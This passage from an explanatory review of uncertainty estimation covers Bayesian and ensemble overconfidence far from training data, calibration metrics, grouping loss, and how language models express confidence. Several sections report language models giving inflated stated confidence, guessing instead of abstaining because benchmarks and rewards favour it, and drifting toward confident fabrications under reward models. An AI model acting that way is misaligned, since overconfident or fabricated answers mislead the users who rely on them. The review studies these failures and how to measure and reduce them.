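To get the prediction, we have to average the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) over this distribution. The average has no exact formula, but the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic function with a rescaled normal cumulative distribution, gives

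confidence ≈ σ(|m| / √(1 + πs²/8)).

If we multiply the input by a growing factor δ, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to δ, and so do m and s. The 1 under the square root then becomes negligible and δ cancels, which leaves

confidence → σ(√(8/π) · r) ≈ σ(1.6 r),

where r is the slope of |m| divided by the slope of s. The table shows the case r = 1, with both m and s equal to δ.

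| δ | Confidence with the mean weights only | Confidence averaged over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Far from the data, almost every draw of the weights gives one class or the other a probability near 1, so the average probability of a class is roughly the share of draws that favour it. If the logit is normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above zero, this share is 0.84, close to the approximation's 0.83. The Bayesian network therefore behaves like an ensemble of infinitely many saturated members, about five in six of which favour the same class.

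A limit below 1 can still be high. With r = 2, the approximation gives 0.96. In the table, the averaged confidence also rises with distance, so the most distant input looks the least uncertain. For the confidence to approach 0.5, the standard deviation would have to grow faster than the mean, which later methods achieve by adding infinitely many features to the model. Kristiadi and colleagues' general bound for the last layer can also be too loose to be useful:

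limit ≤ σ(‖μ‖ / √(π λ/8)),

where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the bound equals 1 to more than thirty decimal places.

Kristiadi and colleagues used Laplace approximations in their experiments, which take the trained weights as the mean and compute the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them. This requires no retraining, and in the two-class approximation it leaves every predicted class unchanged. The user must still choose a prior variance for the weights. A larger value lowers confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs and can make the network underconfident there. The usual choice maximises the likelihood of validation data, which lie close to the training data, so Kristiadi and colleagues instead chose a value that gave high confidence on validation images and low confidence on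 random noise.

On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, the original two-class networks had a mean confidence of at least 98.8%. A Bayesian approximation of the last layer lowered this to between 51% and 68%. It also lowered confidence on familiar images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% for a network distinguishing two handwritten digits. Results varied more for networks with ten or a hundred classes, which the theorem doesn't cover and which were tested on noise multiplied by 2,000.

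| Trained on | Original network | Last-layer approximation | All-layer approximation (Kronecker-factored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer approximation clearly failed on MNIST in this test, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods did well. The all-layer results are closer to moderate uncertainty. For CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 61.8% on the noise and 86.5% on familiar images, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 87.6%. Many very distant noise inputs therefore had the same confidence as ordinary photographs.

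On unfamiliar natural images, the Bayesian methods changed the confidence values more than their ranking. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer approximation lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar photographs, and AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Temperature scaling achieved 96.1%.

### Six methods on data with known probabilities

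Real datasets rarely include the true probability of each class, so researchers can't easily tell whether a moderate prediction is reasonable. Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by generating points in the plane from two overlapping classes with known distributions. Most of their data lay within 30 units of the centre. They tested six methods on points between 80 and 120 units away ("near") and between 700 and 1,000 units away ("far").

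Four of the methods used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble whose loss encourages disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process, whose predictions depend on the distance to the training points, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how those points are distributed. Uncertainty was the standard deviation of the estimated class probability.

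All six methods were fairly well calibrated where data were plentiful. But on both the near and far points, the ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability close to 1, with uncertainty close to zero. Evidential deep learning gave noisier probabilities of around 0.9 on one dataset. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The Dirichlet process mixture also had high uncertainty, but its probabilities moved towards 1 as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

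These ensembles failed by being confident rather than moderately uncertain, as we should expect when saturated members all favour the same class. One class dominates the outer edge of the data, so every member probably extends that class outwards. Such predictions can be right, and in the outer part of one dataset's test set, the networks' probabilities almost perfectly matched the true ones. But the ensemble was just as certain at a distance of 1,000, where it had no data to support that certainty.

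When Grefsrud and colleagues made the two classes statistically identical, predictions far from the training data varied greatly with the training settings and the direction for both ensembles and for Monte Carlo dropout. With suitable settings, evidential deep learning gave probabilities of 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty. Even the Gaussian process, whose probabilities stayed near 0.5, gave almost no uncertainty once it had enough data, because its fitted variance shrank towards zero.

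Grefsrud and colleagues also looked for settings that would solve the problem in the main datasets. The ReLU networks that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data had learned that data poorly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, only sometimes raised the uncertainty without reducing accuracy. They warn against generalising beyond their three synthetic datasets.

### Carbon under compression

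The clearest evidence of uncertainty levelling off while the error grows comes from materials science. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and from it the forces on them, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks on 90% of a set of 4,788 quantum-mechanical calculations for diamond, graphite and graphene. They compared four kinds of ensemble with 100 models each:

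- Bootstrap: each network trains on a random resample of the data.
- Dropout: Monte Carlo dropout on one trained network.
- Random initialisation: an ordinary deep ensemble.
- Snapshot: the models are copies of one network, saved every 100 passes through the data late in training.

On familiar arrangements, all four were accurate, and their uncertainties were about as large as their errors. The bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty correlated most strongly with the error but was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the underestimates to the training data, many of which are successive moments from the same simulation. Resampling such data changes little, because a near copy of an omitted example usually remains.

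They then compressed and stretched each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with new quantum-mechanical calculations. For graphite and graphene, the predictions were good near the atoms' natural spacing, but under strong compression or tension the error often grew faster than the uncertainty. For diamond, most of the true energies were more than one standard deviation from the predictions. When diamond was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out while the true energy rose. The training data included diamond, but in arrangements that hardly overlapped with those in this test.

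As the crystals moved further from the training data, the uncertainty rose a little and then levelled off or fell, while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, although graphite and graphene had to be compressed or stretched by up to 20% before it appeared. A rise in uncertainty could indicate that the model had begun to extrapolate, but not how far, because a heavily compressed crystal could have the same uncertainty as one only slightly outside the data.

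Kurniawan and colleagues tested several possible explanations, including saturation. Their networks used tanh units, whose outputs stop changing when the inputs become large, so all the members might become insensitive to further compression. For graphene with a lattice parameter of 2.0 Å, far outside the data, the last layer's units were saturated and the uncertainty was low. At 2.3 Å, the units' outputs were more varied and the uncertainty was higher. But the units were also saturated near the natural spacing, where the networks had plenty of data. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that saturation alone doesn't explain the fall in uncertainty. It could still contribute, since the uncertainty was low at both saturated points.

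SchNet, which represents atoms and their neighbours as a graph, was also overconfident outside the training data, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off, so the design of the network is not the whole explanation either.

Raising the dropout rate from the original 10% widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond but had little effect on the uncertainty or the error for compressed diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve and predicted nearly constant energies.

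Another possible explanation is the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed. Suppose each member's output is c + s·g_k, where c is a constant shared by all members, g_k differs between members, and s shrinks with distance from the training data. When s falls from 1 to 0.25, the spread falls to a quarter of its original value, while the error approaches the difference between c and the true energy. Nobody has measured whether this happens in the carbon networks.

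### Larger networks can disagree less

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found lower epistemic uncertainty in larger networks, although we might expect them to disagree more where data are scarce, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. The study measured epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information of ensembles of ten networks, and of Monte Carlo dropout, while varying network size and the number of training images. On MNIST, larger networks had lower epistemic uncertainty at every training set size. On CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was low for large networks with few training images, where it should have been highest.

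When an ensemble of ten ResNets was trained on fewer than about a thousand CIFAR-10 images, its epistemic uncertainty on familiar test images unexpectedly increased as the training set grew, and it hardly differed between correct and incorrect predictions.

Fellaji and Pennerath then used epistemic uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Detection was worse than chance for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. In both cases, for unknown reasons, the ensemble members disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images, which they had been trained to classify.

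Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that wide networks already average over many different predictors internally. The idea comes from treating whole ensembles as the members of a larger one. If individual networks have a spread of 8, averages of 16 independently trained networks have a spread of only 8/√16 = 2. The remaining disagreement is still present, but it is inside each group. In terms of mutual information,

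total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

As the groups grow, the first term on the right goes to zero, so anyone who compares only the group averages will conclude there is almost no epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he regrouped them from 24 single networks into fewer, larger groups, ending with two groups of 12, the mutual information on house numbers fell sharply and detection gradually got worse.

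If a wide network is like one of these groups, it should contain smaller networks that disagree. Kirsch searched a single wide network trained on MNIST for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the training images well. Together, these subsets recovered most of the mutual information of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Similar experiments on large pretrained image classifiers gave mixed results. Kirsch notes that these results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, and searching for subsets that differ as much as possible may also create some of the disagreement.

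In a theory of infinitely wide networks, training under suitable conditions leads all networks to the same function, whatever their starting weights. In the notation above, e_k then goes to zero everywhere while b remains, so the ensemble has no spread even where it is badly wrong. The networks' outputs must be negligible before training, or some of their initial differences survive away from the data.

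### What disagreement still detects

Unfamiliar inputs can remain just as detectable when ensemble members disagree less about them. When Kirsch widened the networks in ensembles trained on MNIST, mutual information fell on both the digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, and the average difference between the two shrank. The AUROC for separating them still improved slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A threshold chosen for narrow networks would miss more of the clothing if applied to wider ones, but a new threshold based on the wider networks' scores for digits would work about as well as before.

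Fellaji and Pennerath also found that detection of unfamiliar inputs worked well for large networks trained on many images, the usual setup for image classifiers. Kirsch cites earlier comparisons in which deep ensembles did better than more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks, including calibration, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. These benchmarks mostly test whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. An ensemble whose uncertainty levels off can still pass such a test, as long as it levels off above the scores of most familiar inputs.

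## How language models express confidence on unfamiliar questions

An ensemble of large language models would be very expensive to train, so people usually estimate a language model's uncertainty from a single model. The model generates text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its confidence in an answer can mean any of these:

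- Token probability: the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- Stated confidence: a percentage that the model outputs when the prompt asks for one.
- Agreement: the share of repeated answers to the same question that have the same meaning.

Suppose we ask a model in which year a flood destroyed the bridge in a small town, and sample ten answers.

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| "1953" | 3 |
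| "In 1953" | 2 |
| "It happened in 1953" | 2 |
| "1947" | 2 |
| "1961" | 1 |

The token probability of "1953" is probably around 0.3, because some of the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. Seven of the ten samples give 1953, so agreement is 0.7. If we then ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, it may output "95%". Any of these three numbers could be far from the chance that the answer is right.

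Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by computing entropy over meanings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the procedure. It samples several answers, uses a language-inference model to group those that mean the same, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

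where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. In the example this is 0.80 nats, while the entropy over exact wordings is 1.56. The clinical review reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures did. But it targets only confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as an ensemble has no spread when all its members share an error.

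Token probability and agreement between sampled answers come from the same distribution over answers. Stated confidence is generated text, so it can diverge from both. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed not to know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear readout of models' internal values gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right, but stated confidence followed a nearly perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04).

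A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when the model contains better information about whether its answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt just asks for a percentage. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than the stated percentages do. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes evidence that models produce these percentages partly by imitating how people express confidence in the training text.

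### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A language model first trains on a large body of text by minimising the log loss, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple reason why this favours calibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let p̂ be their total probability under the model and p their actual share of the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is

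p̂ − p.

If p̂ is 0.8 and p is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, and the loss is lowest at s = 0.58, where the total falls to 0.7. Training should find such an easy improvement, as in Błasiok and colleagues' argument about classifiers. Because this version of the argument concerns a single threshold, a small difference between p̂ and p guarantees less than a low ECE would.

A calibrated model still makes errors. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a calibrated model that can't answer "I don't know" should spread its probability over all 365 dates, and the date it outputs is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some correction terms. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model's minimum error rate under this bound is about 18% with 100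 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million.

How uncertain a model looks on an unfamiliar question depends partly on how many answers are plausible. If a model blindly guessed someone's birthday, the token probability of its guess would be about 0.003, which is below almost any threshold for flagging uncertain answers. A blind guess has a confidence of 0.25 with four answer options and 0.5 with two.

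After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example responses and often continue with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. The reward may come from checking answers or from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. Maximising reward does not favour calibration as log loss does. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right. Log loss is lowest when the model outputs each answer with exactly that probability. If a right answer earns one point, this model would average 0.30 points, while a model that always chose the first answer would average 0.40. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's token probability towards 1, although its chance of being right is still 0.4. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model.

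Rewards based on human preferences can add a second distortion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward model that favours confident, detailed responses over accurate ones will shift the language model towards detailed fabrications.

Early measurements fit this account. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. Results were also encouraging when models estimated the probability that their own answers were true. Models trained to predict whether they could answer a question partly generalized to new tasks, but their predictions were less well calibrated there. Histograms in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement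 learning and less so afterward.

Fine-tuning affects a model's verbal confidence and its token probabilities differently. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 study of models fine-tuned on human feedback. The confidence percentages in these models' answers could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but were still too high when the prompt was simple.

### What counts as an unfamiliar question

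The support of the training data is even harder to define for text than for images. Almost every long question is a new string of words, so new wording alone is weak evidence that a question is unfamiliar. A reworded question about a famous person is new text about a familiar fact, while a question about an obscure person may have familiar wording but an answer that appears nowhere in the data. Small changes to a question can also matter a great deal. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models fail on "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because this version is rare in training text.

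Language models also have two sets of training data, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues note in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that models tend to output plausible falsehoods on questions outside the pretraining data, and nonsense on prompts outside the fine-tuning data. They studied only the plausible falsehoods.

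Researchers estimate how far a question is from the training data in several ways. Some measure how often a fact occurs in the training text, which requires access to that text. Others write questions whose answers the model could not have seen. Kang and colleagues used the pretrained model's own performance. They gave it a few worked examples followed by the question, and the worse it did, the more unfamiliar they considered the question. This method is practical, but it can't distinguish questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer from those that are familiar but difficult.

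### Guesses learned from unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning teaches a model what to output when it lacks the relevant knowledge. On familiar fine-tuning examples, the model can lower its loss by drawing on associations from pretraining. On unfamiliar examples, it has few such associations, but it can still lower its loss by learning which responses are common among those examples. The best response that ignores the question is the optimal constant solution, computed here from only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples instead of the whole training set. Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess".

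The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, which has short free-form answers. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.70. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. The MMLU cut-off is generous because it includes questions on which the pretrained model already favoured the right answer.

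For MMLU, half of the fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar. In one version, the right answers to both familiar and unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right answers to the unfamiliar examples were split equally between B and C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

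On TriviaQA, a model fine-tuned on the true answers gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the label for every unfamiliar example, increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not matched to unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. The second model's behavior therefore depended on which examples had the label, not on how many did.

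The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining earned either −3 or 0. On MMLU, a random guess earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more under the first reward and abstained more under the second.

These results also explain how a blind guess can have middling confidence. On unfamiliar questions whose right answers are spread evenly over four letters, the first MMLU model's 25% confidence would be calibrated. The second model would have 50% confidence but still be right only 25% of the time. The model can also have 50% confidence on a familiar question if it splits its probability evenly between two options, so a threshold low enough to accept that answer would also accept the blind guess. Confidence on partly familiar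 questions should fall between these blind guesses and confident answers. Kang and colleagues say that such questions still need study.

Reward models can make blind guesses too. When all the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data were correct responses, with a reward of 1, the models' predictions for unfamiliar responses approached 1, whether true or false. When all those examples were incorrect, the predictions approached 0. If 60% had been correct, the blind guess would have been 0.6.

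Kang and colleagues used this to build a reward model that underestimates the rewards of unfamiliar responses. They fine-tuned it on responses sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics and so receive low rewards. They trained the comparison reward model on GPT-3.5's responses. An automatic fact-checker then measured the average share of true facts in long responses.

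| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | Comparison reward model | Cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Book and film plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The cautious version made far fewer false claims than the comparison version and about as many true ones. Its responses on obscure topics were also less detailed, as intended.

The experiments changed the labels and kept the rest of the training fixed, so they provide strong causal evidence for the model tested. But that model, Llama 2 7B, is small and dates from 2023, and each fine-tuned version learned one narrow task. A commercial assistant goes through many rounds of fine-tuning on mixed data, so its blind guess is hard to work out in advance. The experiments also measured token probabilities and sampled answers, not stated percentages.

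### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing, just as the −3 reward for abstaining does. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a response with invented facts.

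Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which does not match its formula.)

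Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Grading | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| t = 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| t = 0.75 | 60 | −20 |

The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much benchmarks have influenced the training of actual models. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments support the part about incentives, since changing only the reward for abstaining turned guesses into abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in several models and datasets. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, and changing the size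 of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers. *I-CALM* (2026) also takes up the argument, but aims to encourage abstention without retraining the model. Both papers build on Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

The incentive to guess better explains why models fail to abstain than why they state inflated confidence percentages. Ordinary grading would not penalise a model for guessing while stating a confidence of 30%.

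### Measurements on recent models

Companies often don't give outside researchers access to token probabilities, so most published comparisons of leading models use stated confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports results on 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence, and the metric is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In autumn 2026, accuracy on the leaderboard ranged from 3% to 55% and calibration error from 20% to 89%. The most accurate model had a calibration error of 39%. The leaderboard listed no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

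The encyclopaedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for named models as of February 2026. The last column below is calculated from the other two. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS error, because an RMS gap is never smaller than the average gap.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34% | 46% | 80% |
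| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% | 89% |

Some of the improvement in calibration error may come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always gave 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 85% at 5% accuracy and 40% at 50% accuracy.

The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 300 wrong. If we keep only those 300, its confidence is 70 percentage points too high. The effect should be weaker for newer models not used in the selection, but it will persist if they make similar errors. Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, and a 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggested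 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used easier questions and a different metric. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, three times per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random with a confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

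Accuracy accounts for part of these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Its score of 0.103 shows that its percentages also helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the best scores here, but its calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* was 46%. The metrics differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can still be poorly calibrated on questions chosen because models fail them.

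A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Of the four categories, these are the closest to questions outside the support of the training data. Models usually stated 25% confidence on them, perhaps partly because the confidence scale marked 25 as the value for a random guess. The stronger models were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on unknowable questions, but it was severely overconfident when asked for a specific word from a well-known book. The wording of the kiosk question makes it obvious that few people could know the answer, but nothing in the wording of a question about a famous book indicates that the model might not recall the word.

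## Why an average calibration score hides failures outside the support

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test images and gives 1,000 of them a confidence of 0.7. Of those 1,000, 800 lie inside the support of its training data, and it gets 560 of them right, which is exactly 70%. The other 200 lie outside the support, and it gets only 40 right, or 20%. Overall, it is right on 600 of the 1,000. If every other confidence bin is perfect, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

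0.1 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.01.

This would normally count as very good calibration, yet the classifier's confidence is 50 percentage points too high on the out-of-support images. Averaging within the bin reduces the gap from 50 points to 10, and averaging over all the bins reduces it to 1. Narrower bins would not help, because all 1,000 images in the bin have the same confidence. With 20 out-of-support images instead of 200, the ECE would be about 0.001, although the classifier would be just as overconfident on each of them.

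### Grouping loss

We could bring the ECE down to zero by changing every 0.7 to 0.6. The classifier would still be right on 70% of one group and 20% of the other, and its confidence would still be the same for both. The cost of giving the same confidence to inputs with different true probabilities is the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe how it fits into the expected value of any proper score. Let S be the stated confidence, Q the true probability that the prediction is right, and C the average of Q over all inputs with the same S. For the Brier score on right and wrong predictions,

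expected score = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the classifier stated the true probabilities. Murphy's decomposition does not separate the last two. If every in-support image in the example has a true probability of 0.7 and every other image 0.2, the losses for the 1,000 images are:

- Calibration: (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01.
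- Grouping: 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04.
- Irreducible: 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.20.

The grouping loss is four times the calibration loss, and changing 0.7 to 0.6 would remove only the calibration loss.

Grouping loss can matter on familiar data too. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, compared with only 20% of another. Even a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can have grouping loss, because reaching that accuracy only requires the stated and true probabilities to fall on the same side of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a stated risk of 0.7 could cover equal numbers of people with true risks of 0.55 and 0.85.

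Grouping loss is hard to measure because most inputs have only one label, which doesn't reveal the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore divide the feature space into regions and compare outcomes between regions for inputs with similar confidence. Suppose the inputs with confidence 0.7 fall into two equally large regions, and the classifier is right on 60% of one and 80% of the other. The grouping loss at that confidence is then at least 0.01, and it may be higher because true probabilities may also vary within each region.

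The estimate needs two corrections. Chance differences between the regions' averages inflate it, so a debiased estimator has to allow for them. Binning the confidences also inflates it. A classifier that states the true probability for every input has zero grouping loss. But if those probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and an analyst puts them all in one bin, their variance of 0.021 looks like grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the inflation from binning and subtract it.

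They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably under distribution shift, which is consistent with the example. But a low estimate wouldn't rule out a failure outside the support. The estimate is a lower bound, and it would be zero if every region contained the same mix of in-support and out-of-support images. Grouping loss is also averaged over the test set, so the 0.04 in the example becomes 0.004 over all 10,000 images.

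### What rankings catch and miss

Researchers often evaluate uncertainty by how well it ranks inputs. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the other 9,000 images in the example are all inside the support, 8,000 with a confidence of 0.95 and 1,000 with 0.5. The AUROC is then

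(8,000 + ½ × 800) / 9,800 = 86%.

Despite the AUROC of 86%, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would flag 10% of the in-support images and none of the out-of-support ones. Catching the out-of-support images would take a threshold above 0.7, which would also flag 18% of the in-support ones. AUROC also doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, so it would be 86% whether the classifier got all 200 out-of-support images right or all of them wrong.

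A risk-coverage curve does take errors into account. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage, which here means the share of predictions accepted, not the share of outcomes inside an interval. The system accepts its most confident predictions first. If it accepts every image with a confidence of at least 0.7, coverage is 90% and the error rate is 8.9%. Without the out-of-support images, the error rate would be 7.3%. These images are only 2% of the accepted predictions but account for 20% of the errors. The curve includes these errors, but slightly harder familiar images could just as well cause a rise of 1.6 points.

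Test sets that are very unlike the training data can make a detection method look better than it is. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) compared methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 95%, and a competing method, CEDL+, reached 93%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the figures were 89% and 77%. House numbers have distinct textures and colours, so a method can do well on them without detecting subtler differences. Testing only on house numbers would have made the two methods look about equally good.

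### Experiments with increasing shift

Measuring calibration separately at each level of shift avoids some of this pooling. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues did this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), an early large comparison of methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities.

All the methods had similarly low ECE when the corruption was mild. As it grew stronger, accuracy and calibration worsened. Networks with temperature scaling were well calibrated on ordinary test images, but their ECE rose significantly under stronger corruption. Deep ensembles of ten networks did best under strong corruption, though five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no improvement at medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did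 not come simply from having more parameters.

Someone choosing a method by its results on familiar data could also choose the wrong one. On MNIST, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted sideways. Ovadia and colleagues plotted the accuracy of predictions above each confidence threshold and found that it was also confidently wrong much less often. Most methods were still highly confident on a dataset with none of the ten digits.

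These experiments used networks with at most 50 layers, and the ranking of methods may differ for current networks. Corruption intensity is also only a rough guide to distance from the support, since the same level of blur can ruin one photograph and barely affect another. ECE at a given intensity therefore still pools images at different distances.

Haußmann and colleagues used a simpler setting, in which the boundary of the data is known. They sampled training points from a limited interval of a one-dimensional function and compared four methods:

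- a Gaussian process;
- a Bayesian neural network;
- an ensemble trained to disagree;
- a network with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data.

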